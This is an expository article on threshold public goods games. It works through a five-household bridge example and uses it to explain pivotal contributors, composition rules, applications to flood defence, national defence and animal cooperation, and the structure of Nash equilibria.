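# Threshold public goods games

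## What a threshold adds to a public goods game

A threshold public goods game is a model of shared funding in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to something that will benefit all of them, and the benefit arrives only if enough of them contribute. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and biologists all study it. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, gives the examples of friends who pool their money for a party that none of them could afford alone, and of countries that cut greenhouse-gas emissions to keep warming below a critical level. The threshold is the only difference between this game and the better-known linear public goods game, in which every contribution adds the same amount to everyone's benefit.

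### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they paid for it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for the neighbour who refused to chip in as well as for the one who paid. The economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) shaped much of the later work on the subject, based his definition on this difficulty of keeping anyone out. The difficulty gives people a reason to enjoy the good while leaving others to pay for it, which economists call free riding.

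In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of choices. In the games here, the payoff is what a player gains from the good minus what the player pays. The players choose at the same time, and the standard analysis assumes that each wants the highest payoff for themselves. A choice is dominant if it gives its player more than any alternative would, no matter what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. If every player has a dominant choice, those choices form the only Nash equilibrium.

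### The linear game

Suppose five households share a private road, and each can pay 10 towards repairing it. Every payment mends a further stretch, which is worth 8 to each of the five households, the payer included. Write m for the number of households that pay, c for the cost of paying, and r for what each payment returns to every member of the group. The payoffs are:

- contributor: r × m − c
- non-contributor: r × m

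If a household expects two of the others to pay, it gets 2 × 8 = 16 by staying out and 3 × 8 − 10 = 14 by paying. Paying leaves it 2 worse off however many others pay, because it gets back only 8 of its own 10, so not paying is the dominant choice. But each payment also gives 8 to each of the other four households, for a total benefit of 40. If all five pay, each ends up with 40 − 10 = 30. If all five make the dominant choice, each ends up with nothing. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Public good games and cooperation* uses the same cost and return for four farmers and an irrigation project. Each farmer gets zero when all four could have had 22 each.

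Any linear game with n players has this structure if r < c < n × r. Paying is a loss for the payer because r is smaller than c, but a gain for the group because n × r is larger than c. Here r is 8, c is 10 and n × r is 40. Economists and psychologists call such a conflict a social dilemma.

The dominance argument describes the incentives correctly but predicts behaviour only roughly. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes a simple one in which four students get $5 each and put as much of it as they like into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them, so each dollar returns 50 cents to its giver. Self-interested players would give nothing, but groups generally give between $8 and $12 of their $20. Predictions for games with a threshold call for the same caution.

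### One changed rule

Now suppose the households want a small bridge instead, and three payments of 10 will cover it. With fewer than three there is no bridge and no benefit. With three or more, every household gets 40. The group and the cost are as before, and so is the benefit when all five pay. With k for the number of contributors needed and b for each member's benefit if the good arrives, the payoffs are:

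- contributor: b − c if m is at least k, and −c if m is smaller
- non-contributor: b if m is at least k, and 0 if m is smaller

In the example, n = 5, k = 3, b = 40 and c = 10. The table shows how much one household's payment adds to its own benefit, before and after subtracting the 10 it pays.

| Other households that pay | Benefit added, linear game | Benefit added, threshold game | After the cost, linear game | After the cost, threshold game |
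|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 | −2 | +30 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −10 |

A household receives 40 from five payments in either game. Each payment adds 8 in the linear game, whereas the third payment adds all 40 in the threshold game.

A player is pivotal when their own contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) defines this as exactly k − 1 of the others contributing, which in the example means exactly two other households paying. A pivotal household gains 30 by paying. Any other household loses 10 by paying, because the project either fails anyway or would have succeeded without its money. Not paying is therefore no longer dominant, but paying is not dominant either, and the best choice depends on what the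 others do.

Since the players choose at the same time, a household has to guess how many others will pay. Paying is worthwhile on average if the chance of being pivotal, multiplied by b, exceeds c. In the example, that chance must exceed 10/40, or one in four. Suppose a household thinks that each of the other four will pay with probability one half, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly two of them pay is then 6/16, or 37.5%, so a payment brings 15 on average and costs 10. If the household thinks each neighbour is 90% likely to pay, the chance of exactly two falls to about 5%, and a payment brings about 2 on average. The chance is also about 5% if each neighbour is only 10% likely to pay, so in both cases the household does better on average by not paying. In the linear game the household doesn't need to guess, because paying loses it 2 whatever the neighbours do.

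The players' incentives depend on the height of the threshold. With k = 1, any single household can secure the bridge for everyone, and each would rather somebody else did. This is called the volunteer's dilemma. With k = 5, no household can free ride, because a single refusal stops the project. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, treats that case as a version of the Assurance Game, in which each player wants to contribute as long as everyone else does. At thresholds in between, households are tempted to free ride and also risk that too few others will contribute. Nöldeke and Peña use the name "teamwork dilemma" for games with k above 1.

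### How much of the dilemma is left

Abele and Stasser (2005) argue in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games* that a game with a threshold lacks two defining features of a public goods dilemma: the individual's interest no longer always conflicts with the group's, and the individual is no longer always better off giving nothing. They describe it as a dilemma with an embedded coordination game, in which players do well only if their choices fit together.

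With a threshold, free riding is no longer a dominant strategy, but the temptation to free ride remains. When three households pay for the bridge, those three end up with 30 each and the other two with 40 each, so every household would rather be one of the two. The threshold also changes what is best for the group. In the linear game, the five households do best when all of them pay, for a combined 150. In the threshold game, they do best when exactly three pay, for a combined 170, because a fourth or fifth payment adds nothing. The group therefore has to settle who pays, which it doesn't need to do in the linear game.

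A threshold does not always stop non-contribution from being a dominant strategy. The pivotal payment must be worth its cost to the person who makes it, and Hovi shows how a seemingly cooperative agreement can violate this condition. In his example, fishermen want a lighthouse and agree to split its cost equally among those who sign up. Suppose the lighthouse costs 50 in total, is worth 40 to each fisherman, and will be built if at least one signs. A lone signer would pay 50 for something worth 40. If someone else has signed, the lighthouse will be built anyway, so another signer would only take on a share of the cost. Not signing is therefore dominant, even though the lighthouse is either provided in full or not at all.

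Experiments suggest that the change in incentives affects behaviour. Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021), in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, compared the two structures, with 120 participants in their first experiment. Groups of three played the owners of companies beside a lake. In the symmetric version, each owner began a round with 30 pollution tokens and chose how many to process cleanly, at $1 million each, and how many to dump. Under the linear rule, every dumped token cost the group $2 million, split equally among the three, so dumping was always cheaper for the owner who did it. Under the threshold rule, the group paid $180 million if it dumped more than 45 of its 90 tokens, and nothing otherwise. Participants dumped less under the threshold rule, and their groups had lower costs.

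The level of the threshold matters for interpreting this result. Kas and colleagues deliberately required the group to clean up half its tokens, which is more than the 37.7% that people contribute on average in linear games. If the rule had required only a fifth, a sensible group would have stopped there, and the linear game might well have produced more cooperation.

### Fixed payments and free amounts

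The game has two versions. In the fixed-payment version, which the bridge example follows, each player pays either a set amount or nothing, and the good needs a certain number of payers. In the free-amount version, each player decides how much to give, and the good needs a certain total. Each player starts with an endowment e and gives q of it. If Q is the sum of everyone's gifts and T is the required total, a player's payoff is e − q plus the benefit b when Q is at least T, and e − q otherwise.

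Under the free-amount rule, the five households could raise the 30 for their bridge by giving 6 each, leaving each 34 ahead. The fixed-payment version doesn't allow this even split, because three households must give 10 and two nothing. With free amounts, how much a household must give to be pivotal also depends on how much the others give. If the other four have given a total of 24, a household does best to give exactly 6, because giving 5 would lose the 5 without getting the bridge built, and giving 7 would waste 1.

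Abele and Stasser describe a game in which three players hold four units each and the pool needs nine. Each unit a player keeps is worth 3 to her. If the pool reaches nine, it pays every player twice the number of units in it. If all three keep everything, each gets 12. If each gives three units, each gets 18 from the pool and 3 from the unit she kept, for a total of 21. A player who finds only five units in the pool should give all four of hers, because she then gets 18 instead of the 12 she would get by keeping them. Abele and Stasser add that people in such experiments usually give three, with little variation, because the required total divides evenly among the players.

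Splitting the cost is harder when players differ. *Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players* (2023) deals with players who have unequal endowments, rewards and ability to turn money into progress towards the threshold. They all want the group to succeed, but each would like a different split.

Some games mix the versions. In *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021), each player contributes either a whole endowment or nothing, as with a decision to get vaccinated. Endowments may differ, so reaching the threshold depends on the total contributed rather than the number of contributors.

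Results from games where players must give all or nothing do not necessarily hold when players can choose how much to give, or vice versa. Hovi warned of this on theoretical grounds, since a yes-or-no model simplifies situations in which people can choose among many levels of effort. The experiment in *Provision of step‐level public goods with continuous contribution* supports him. Twelve groups of five played a threshold game and contributed more when players could choose the amount than when they had to give all or nothing.

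In the basic form of either version, players get no refund if the group falls short, and payments above the threshold add no benefit. If only two households pay for the bridge, they lose their 20, and if all five pay, the extra 20 buys nothing. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) also gives no benefit for exceeding the threshold, in a recycling task for two people with 56 items each and a joint threshold of 84. Neither can reach 84 alone, and a player whose partner recycles all 56 has no reason to recycle more than 28. In some other designs, surplus payments keep raising the benefit, as in the pool that pays out twice its contents. Some return players' money when the group falls short, so they don't risk losing it.

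### Other names and where the idea came from

The same game goes by several names. Psychologists tend to use the term "step-level public goods", and many experimenters use "provision point", meaning the threshold itself. Feige notes that "provision point" fits best where the rules return some of the surplus. Economists often use "discrete public good", and political scientists often use "lumpy public good", a term Hovi takes from Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward's 1982 work. The fixed-payment version is also called a participation game. Feige remarked in 2016 that the field still had no standard notation, and symbols do differ from paper to paper.

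Economists usually start from Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984), which analysed a good that needs enough fixed contributions to be provided, with and without refunds. McBride (2003) credits them with the first model of collective action as voluntary contributions towards a discrete public good. Experiments had begun a little earlier, and Feige dates the first wave to Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames's studies of 1979 and 1980.

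Political scientists reached the idea at about the same time. In the experiments reported in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983), groups that could talk beforehand chose exactly as many payers as the good required. The study's explanation rests on "criticalness", its term for being pivotal. Each person chosen knows that the good depends on their payment and that the others chosen are in the same position, so paying is reasonable although it is not a dominant strategy.

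Biologists came to thresholds through the evolution of cooperation, where they call contributors cooperators and non-contributors defectors. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 paper as an example of work on groups in which one individual's change of behaviour can produce a large, sudden change in everyone's payoff, and lists Lee Dugatkin's 1990 paper among the early threshold models. Its analysis starts from what a player gains by switching from defecting to cooperating, for each possible number of cooperators among the others. For the five households, these gains are −10, −10, +30, −10 and −10, as shown in the last column of the table above. The players in a biological model need not calculate anything, since the strategy that earns more becomes more common.

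## Flood defences, national defence and other goods that may have a threshold

The households' bridge has a threshold because covering its cost takes at least three payments of 10. Writers on threshold games also use larger examples, such as flood protection and national defence, where no builder's quote sets the threshold. Whether these goods have a threshold depends on how separate contributions combine and how much each addition to the combined amount is worth.

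### How contributions combine

In economics, a social composition function is the rule that turns separate contributions into the amount of a public good available to everyone. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) credits the term to the economist Jack Hirshleifer.

- Under the sum rule, everyone gets 16, as in the linear game.
- With a threshold on the sum, the contributions still add up to 16, but they bring the full benefit if the good needs 15 and nothing if it needs 20.
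- Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount, so everyone gets 2. A convoy that stays together, for example, moves at the speed of its slowest ship.
- Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the amount, so everyone gets 9. If several laboratories look for the same vaccine, the most successful one determines what the public receives.

A threshold applies after contributions have been combined, and the combined value can be either their sum or their minimum. The experiment in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares thresholds under both rules.

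Some goods fall between these cases. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting every weight after the first to 0 gives the weakest link. Cornes and Hartley use a single formula for the whole range. In its simplest form, the amount available is (g₁^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the g's are the contributions. Setting ρ to 1 gives the sum. As ρ grows, the largest contribution counts for more and the rule approaches best shot, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches weakest link. With ρ = 2, contributions of 3 and 4 produce 5, between the largest contribution (4) and the sum (7).

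When each household can only pay a fixed amount or nothing, the weakest-link and best-shot rules become threshold games. Under weakest link, the benefit depends on the smallest contribution, which is positive only if every household pays, so k = n. Under best shot, it depends on the largest contribution, which is positive if at least one household pays, so k = 1, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The table gives the benefit to each of the five households, before subtracting the 10 that a contributor pays.

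| Households that pay | Sum | Threshold of three | Weakest link | Best shot | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| 3 | 24 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 39 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the last column, the first and last contributions add little and the middle ones add a lot. A common formula for this S-shaped curve is b / (1 + e^(−s(m − h))), where m is the number of contributors, h is the midpoint of the rise and s is its steepness. The column uses h = 2.5 and s = 2.5, rounded to whole numbers. If s is 10, two contributors produce less than 0.3 and three produce 39.7, almost exactly as in the threshold column. A threshold is therefore the extreme case of an S-shaped curve, in which the whole rise comes from one contribution.

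### Dams and dykes

A dam paid for from a community's common fund comes close to a pure threshold good. The threshold applies to the total raised, since it doesn't matter whose money pays for which part of the wall. *Cooperation in the face of crisis* (Fontanari, 2024) analyses a game in which "half a dam is no better than none". The game assumes fixed payments, so the dam needs a minimum number of contributors. Missing the target brings only a chance of disaster, which makes the game a collective-risk dilemma.

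This description fits a dam when a community is raising money for a settled design, but it fits less well when the community is still deciding how high to build. Suppose a river rises above three metres ten times a century, above four metres twice, and above five metres once in 250 years. Raising the dam from three metres to four prevents eight floods a century, and raising it to five prevents a further 1.6. Any one flood either tops the dam or doesn't, but the protection that people buy in advance grows gradually with height, and each metre adds less than the one before.

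When people build dykes separately, the protection of the whole area equals the height of the lowest dyke. Hirshleifer's best-known illustration, from 1983, is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how high a dyke to build on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a two-player version from a textbook, in which each player either contributes or doesn't. Contributing costs 1, and each player gains 2 if both contribute, so both end up 1 ahead. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and if neither contributes, both get 0. In the terms used here, this is a threshold game with n = 2, k = 2, b = 2 and c = 1.

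If owners can choose any height, Anarchia no longer has a single threshold. Cornes and Hartley show that each owner's best reply is to match the lowest of the other dykes, up to the height that the owner would choose if everyone had to build the same. Suppose three owners' ideal common heights are two, three and four metres. Every common height from zero to two metres is then a Nash equilibrium. All three owners prefer the higher equilibria, but raising one stretch alone keeps out no more water.

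Brooks objects that nothing stops an owner from building a wall around their own plot. In his version, two people each own half of a square island. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and each plot's full boundary is as long as three. Suppose a wall costs 5 per side and dry land is worth 40 to each owner. An owner whose neighbour refuses to build can still wall in their own plot for 15 and gain 25, whereas the weakest-link game would leave them with nothing. Free riding also becomes possible again, because the neighbour can now use the wall across the middle of the island and need only build along the coast. The two owners then build five sides of wall, although four would protect the whole island.

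The objection is sound for two large plots but weaker for many small ones. If four people each own a quarter of the square, each owner's coast is as long as one side of the square and the plot's whole boundary is twice that, so protecting a plot alone costs twice as much as doing one's share. With two owners, it costs one and a half times as much.

### The composition rules in the laboratory

On the imaginary island of Anarchia, an owner who skimps on a dyke is flooded along with everyone else, so theory predicts little free riding under the weakest-link rule. It predicts the most under the best-shot rule, where one person's contribution serves everybody. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested these predictions, and the one for the sum rule, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1989. Players behaved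 much as the theory predicted under all three rules when they moved in turn, but only partly so when they submitted sealed bids at the same time.

David Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the payoffs of the best-shot game. Two players moved one after the other, and the larger of their contributions determined a benefit that both received. A contribution of $1.64 gave each player $1.95, one of $3.28 gave $3.70, and one of $4.10 gave $4.50. A player whose partner gives nothing does best to give $3.28, for a profit of 42 cents. If the partner has already given something, it never pays to give anything. For example, if the partner has given $1.64, a contribution of $3.28 raises the benefit by only $1.75. A first mover who understands this gives nothing and the second mover gives $3.28, so the first earns $3.70 and the second 42 cents. Levine writes that this is more or less what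 happened.

The result depends on players knowing each other's payoffs. When Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth repeated the game in 1992 with fixed roles, first movers who knew both payoffs contributed nothing in any of the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, one player still gave $3.28 and the other nothing in most pairs, but the first mover paid in more than half of those pairs. A first mover who pays never finds out that the partner would have paid instead.

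*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared best shot with the sum rule, under which contributions add up, using 126 students in 14 rounds with changing partners. Units of the good cost 10 cents each. One player in each pair, Red, would buy nine units if acting alone, and the other, Blue, would buy eight. When Red moved first, theory predicted the same outcome under both rules: Red buys nothing and earns $1.14, while Blue buys eight units and earns $0.35. Over the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot games ended this way, against 17% of sum-rule games. When the players chose at the same time under the sum rule, theory predicted that Red would buy all nine units, but only 1% of games ended that way. Instead, the two players gave nearly equal amounts.

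Andreoni and colleagues attribute the gap to the players' options. Under the sum rule, both can give something, which makes their earnings more equal and leaves the disadvantaged player better off. Under best shot, the smaller contribution is wasted, so the players cannot share the burden efficiently. Threshold goods also differ in whether they allow sharing. Five households can pay for the bridge together by giving 6 each, but they cannot share the task of a single volunteer.

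The optimistic forecast for weakest-link goods holds only in small groups. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, report that groups of two or three usually do well, whereas contributions in larger groups tend to fall quickly to the minimum. In their game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns 0.6 + 0.2 × (the lowest number anyone picked) − 0.1 × (their own number). If everyone picks 7, each earns 1.3. Picking 1 guarantees 0.7, but picking 7 earns only 0.1 if someone else picks 1.

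If each of the others will pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 earns more on average only if the chance that all of them pick 7 exceeds one half. If each person is 90% likely to do so, that chance is 90% with one partner but about 48% with seven. People who would all be better off with high dykes can therefore settle on low ones without anybody trying to free ride. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a four-person group choose first, in public, which helped some groups, but most still did badly.

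### National defence

Treating national defence as a threshold good means assuming that everyone in the country shares the protection, that contributions add up to one total, that a total below some level gives no protection, and that contributions above that level add no more.

The claim that everyone shares the benefit is the strongest of the four. An army that keeps invaders out protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers. The claim is weaker for allied countries, because a brigade guarding one border cannot guard another at the same time.

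Whether contributions add up depends on the kind of defence. Contributions of money and troops roughly do. Brooks quotes the protection of a military front as a standard example of a weakest-link good, since an enemy can break through at the weakest point. A nuclear arsenal is closer to a best-shot good, because one ally's weapons may deter attacks on all the others.

The claim that a force below some level gives no protection is much harder to justify, because an army too small to stop an invasion can still slow it down, increase the attacker's losses and give allies time to arrive. A better argument for a threshold is that an attacker either attacks or doesn't, so some amount of force must be just enough to change the decision. But the defenders don't know that amount. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 units. Then 60 units give a 20% chance of deterring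 the attack, and every further ten units up to 100 add another 20 percentage points, so the people paying for the defence get a steady increase in expected protection instead of a single jump.

The last claim also fails, except perhaps for a short time. Unlike a river, a rival state can respond to defences by building more tanks, so a force that was sufficient last year may be insufficient now, and a surplus may turn out to be useful.

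The economics of alliances began with a model in which the benefit of defence rises gradually. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser assumed that each ally values the alliance's total force, and values each addition less as the total grows. A large country has more to protect, so it goes on buying after a small one would have stopped, which leaves the small country little reason to add anything. The payoffs in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment give an extreme case. Each player's benefit is α × ln G, where G is the total provided and α measures how much the player values the good. One more unit is worth about α/G, so a player who pays 1 per unit stops when G reaches α. If one country has an α of 9 and another an α of 8, the first provides nine units and the second none. In Olson and Zeckhauser's own model, smaller allies give something, but less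 than their share. Olson and Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO's figures for 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

That finding doesn't rule out a threshold. If American forces alone were enough to pass it, the smaller allies would have no reason to contribute either. The two accounts differ on how the other allies would respond to a series of small American cuts. If the benefit rises gradually with spending, each cut would give them a reason to spend a little more. If there is a threshold, they would have no reason to react until the total was about to fall below it, and then they would have a strong one.

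Later work questioned whether defence is a single good. Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley's survey *Economics of Alliances* (2001) treats military spending as producing several things: deterrence that all allies share, protection that thins out as forces cover more ground, and benefits that only the spender enjoys, such as guarding its own coast. A country has a reason to pay for these private benefits whatever its allies do. Sandler and Hartley relate the balance among the three to strategy. After NATO moved in the late 1960s from the threat of massive nuclear retaliation towards a greater reliance on conventional forces, the link between a member's size and its defence burden weakened. A threshold model in which every player receives the same benefit b leaves out this mixture of shared and private benefits.

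NATO's spending targets look like thresholds. In 2014 the allies agreed to move towards spending 2% of their national output on defence. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025 they set a new target of 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending, such as infrastructure. By NATO's count, three allies met the 2% guideline in 2014, and all allies were on course to meet it in 2025.

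These numbers are political targets and do not mark a threshold in the good itself. The alliance's protection does not jump when a member's spending rises from 1.9% to 2% of its output. The target also applies to each country's spending as a share of its own output, whereas protection depends on the allies' combined forces, and 2% of American output pays for far more than 2% of Luxembourg's. The allies link the 3.5% to NATO's capability targets, which set out the forces that planners think the alliance's defence plans require. Those targets come closer to an estimated threshold, but they are a judgement about risk, and a force that falls slightly short of them still provides protection. A spending target can nevertheless create a step in a government's incentives, because missing it brings criticism.

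### Hunting and territory

Biologists have measured some of these curves directly. For *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison* (2014), Daniel MacNulty and colleagues watched wolves hunt in Yellowstone National Park. Success against elk stopped improving at two to six wolves. Bison are about three times harder to catch, and success against them levelled off only at nine to thirteen wolves, with some signs of improvement beyond that. The flat part of each curve matches the threshold game, in which extra contributors add nothing. Below that, the chance of a kill rises with group size, which a single step would describe badly.

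Each animal's benefit from a hunt also shrinks as more animals share the meat. A bridge is worth 40 to each household however many households use it, but a carcass that is plenty for five wolves may be too little for fifteen. Shared meat is therefore only partly a public good, even if a wolf that hung back during the chase can eat from it.

A territory is a better match, since every member of the group can use it, even those that did not help defend it. In *Complex Cooperative Strategies in Group-Territorial African Lions* (1995), Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer played recordings of unfamiliar lions' roars to prides in Tanzania. Some lionesses regularly led the approach towards the loudspeaker, while others lagged behind. When the pride needed them more, some laggards lagged less, as a player who contributes only when pivotal would, but others lagged even further. An earlier playback study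 by Karen McComb, Packer and Anne Pusey (1994) found that lionesses approached more readily when they outnumbered the intruders. The number of defenders needed thus depends on the number of opponents, as it does for armies.

### When a step is a fair approximation

We can use the S-shaped column of the table to test how much is lost by treating a gradual good as a threshold good. The five payments add 1, 8, 22, 8 and 1 to each household's benefit. Each payment costs 10, so only the third returns more than it costs the payer. A household should therefore pay only if exactly two others do, as with the bridge. Treating the good as a threshold good leads to the right choice here, but it overstates the pivotal household's gain as 30 instead of 12.

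The threshold model's advice is wrong at other costs. If a payment costs 7, the second, third and fourth payments each return more than they cost, so a household should pay when one, two or three others do. If it costs 25, no payment is worthwhile for the payer and not contributing is a dominant choice, as in the linear game, but the threshold model would still predict a gain of 15 for a pivotal household.

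Treating the benefit as a step also gives the wrong answer about what is best for the group. With the cost back at 10, a fourth payment is worth 8 to each of the five households, or 40 in all. The group earns 155 with four contributors and 125 with three. In the threshold model, the fourth payment would cost 10 and add no benefit.

Group size also matters, because a benefit curve that looks like a step when plotted for the whole group may rise only gradually with each person's payment. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, the benefit to each might climb evenly from 0 to 40 between the 475th payment and the 525th. Each payment in that range would cost the payer 10 and add 0.80 to the payer's own benefit. A true step may be no different to someone who can only guess how many others will pay, since a one-in-fifty chance of making the payment that secures a benefit of 40 is also worth 0.80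 on average.

The difference between a step and a ramp appears when people can agree on who pays, as groups did in the 1983 experiments on minimal contributing sets. If the town's good has a true step at 500 payments and the town lists 500 people to pay, anyone who drops out saves 10 but loses 40. On the ramp, anyone on the list who drops out saves 10 and loses only 0.80. A dam with a fixed design can therefore support such an agreement, but an army that deters slightly better with each additional soldier cannot, unless its contributors are few and large enough for each to make a visible difference.

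## Equilibria: nobody contributes, or exactly enough people do

An agreement on who pays for the bridge can hold because each of the three payers would lose by dropping out. Three payers and two non-payers therefore form a Nash equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed in 1984 that the fixed-payment game without refunds has only one other kind of equilibrium, in which nobody pays. Their result holds if b is larger than c, the good needs at least two contributors, and players don't randomize their choices.

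### The eleven equilibria of the bridge game

To find the equilibria, we check for each possible number of payers whether any household would do better by changing its own choice. The table gives what a household gets now and what it would get if it alone switched.

| Households that pay | A payer gets | If it stopped paying | A non-payer gets | If it paid | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
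| 0 | – | – | 0 | −10 | yes |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | no |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | no |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | yes |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 | no |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | – | – | no |

With two payers, each payer would save 10 by stopping, and each of the other three households would gain 30 by joining. With four or five payers, any one of them could stop and still cross the bridge. Zero and three are the only numbers of payers at which every household would lose by switching alone.

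The same steps work for other numbers. If nobody pays, a household that starts paying loses c. If some households pay but fewer than k, each of them saves c by stopping. If more than k pay, each payer can stop, save c and still get b. If exactly k pay, a payer who stops gives up b to save c, and a non-payer who starts spends c and gains nothing.

There are ten ways to choose three households out of five, so the bridge game has ten equilibria with a bridge and one without. The number grows quickly as the group gets larger. If a good needs ten payers out of twenty, there are 184,756 ways to choose them.

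Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, illustrate the game with an email from a boss who needs exactly two staff members to serve as trade union representatives. Everyone on the staff wants to be represented, but volunteering makes sense only for someone who expects exactly one colleague to volunteer. They distinguish the problem of efficiency, since a group can get stuck with no volunteers although everybody would prefer two, from the problem of coordination, since even a group determined to succeed has to settle on one of many pairs.

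The coordination problem has the same form when some players contribute more than others. Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, defines a minimal supporting set as a set of contributors who are enough for the project to succeed, but not if any one of them leaves. Each such set is an equilibrium if every member values the good above the cost of contributing. Suppose one of the five households is rich and its fixed payment is 20, while the others still pay 10 and the bridge still costs 30. The rich household and any one neighbour can then fund the bridge, as can any three of the four poorer households, so there are four minimal supporting sets of each kind. Bolle points out that such equilibria are hard to choose between, because moving from one to another always makes somebody worse off.

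Dufwenberg and Patel ask whether people's wish to repay kindness could determine who contributes. In the basic game it can't. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla need two volunteers, and Ben and Carla have come forward. Ann may be grateful to Ben, but volunteering would do nothing for him, because he has the job either way. Her volunteering would help him if extra volunteers shared the work, so Dufwenberg and Patel analyse a version with this rule, in which volunteers also do no work if too few come forward. If Ann and Ben care enough about repaying each other and Carla has no such ties, Ann would join to lighten Ben's load, and Carla could then leave. Ann and Ben volunteering is then the only outcome in which every player would lose by switching. With other patterns of friendship, there can be several such outcomes or none.

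### Two reasons not to pay

A household may keep its 10 because it fears that too few others will pay and its money will be wasted, or because it hopes that enough others will pay without it. In the bridge game, the fear is justified if none or one of the others pays, and the hope is justified if three or four do. In all of these cases, paying would leave the household 10 worse off, so both motives lead it to keep its money. A promise to return the money if the bridge isn't built would ease the fear but would not affect the hope of free riding.

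Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, call these motives fear and greed and use them to distinguish three well-known games for two players:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Fear and greed are both present.
- In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each would like the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure that the other will go straight prefers to swerve. Only greed is present. Biologists call it the snowdrift game.
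- In the assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is happy to join in if the other does. Only fear is present.

The five households' motives for not paying depend on the threshold. If the bridge needs all five payments, no household can enjoy it without paying, so the only motive is fear that another household won't pay. There are two equilibria, one in which everyone pays and one in which nobody does, and all five households prefer the first. Hovi gives the example of a quiet Sunday in the suburbs, which one neighbour with a lawn mower can spoil. He considers such a good very fragile even though everybody prefers it. A resident who wrongly suspects that one neighbour doesn't value the quiet has no reason to leave their own grass long.

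If one payment is enough, as in the volunteer's dilemma, no player has to fear paying in vain. Each of the five equilibria has one payer, and the only reason not to pay is the hope that a neighbour will. When a good needs several volunteers, no player can guarantee success alone, so Hovi expects such goods to fare worse than goods that need one, other things being equal.

With k = 3 both motives are present, but the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Peña and Nöldeke extend the three games to larger groups by tracking how a player's gain from cooperating changes as more of the others cooperate. In their many-player prisoner's dilemma this gain is never positive. In chicken it changes once from positive to negative, and in the stag hunt once from negative to positive. For the bridge with k = 1 the gains are 30, −10, −10, −10 and −10, so the game is chicken. With k = 5 they are −10 four times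 and then 30, so it is a stag hunt. With k = 3 they are −10, −10, 30, −10 and −10, which changes sign twice, so the game is none of the three.

Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward described a case of this mixed kind in 1982, and Hovi retells it. A committee is voting on a proposal, a known number of members will attend to oppose it, and a tie means rejection. If there are two opponents and five supporters, three supporters must attend for the proposal to pass. Like the five households, each supporter would rather stay home and have the proposal pass anyway, and would waste the trip if fewer than two other supporters came.

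Political theorists have disagreed over how to classify such situations. In *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, Hampton (1987) objected to treating every free-rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. For goods that come in a single step, she proposed the battle of the sexes as the model. In that game, a couple want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different outing, and neither gains by abandoning a plan that both expect to follow. Hampton concluded that people can reach agreement more easily over such goods than in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. Sollars (2003) replied that she had not given a condition that clearly separates her examples from chicken, so her conclusion did not follow as it stood.

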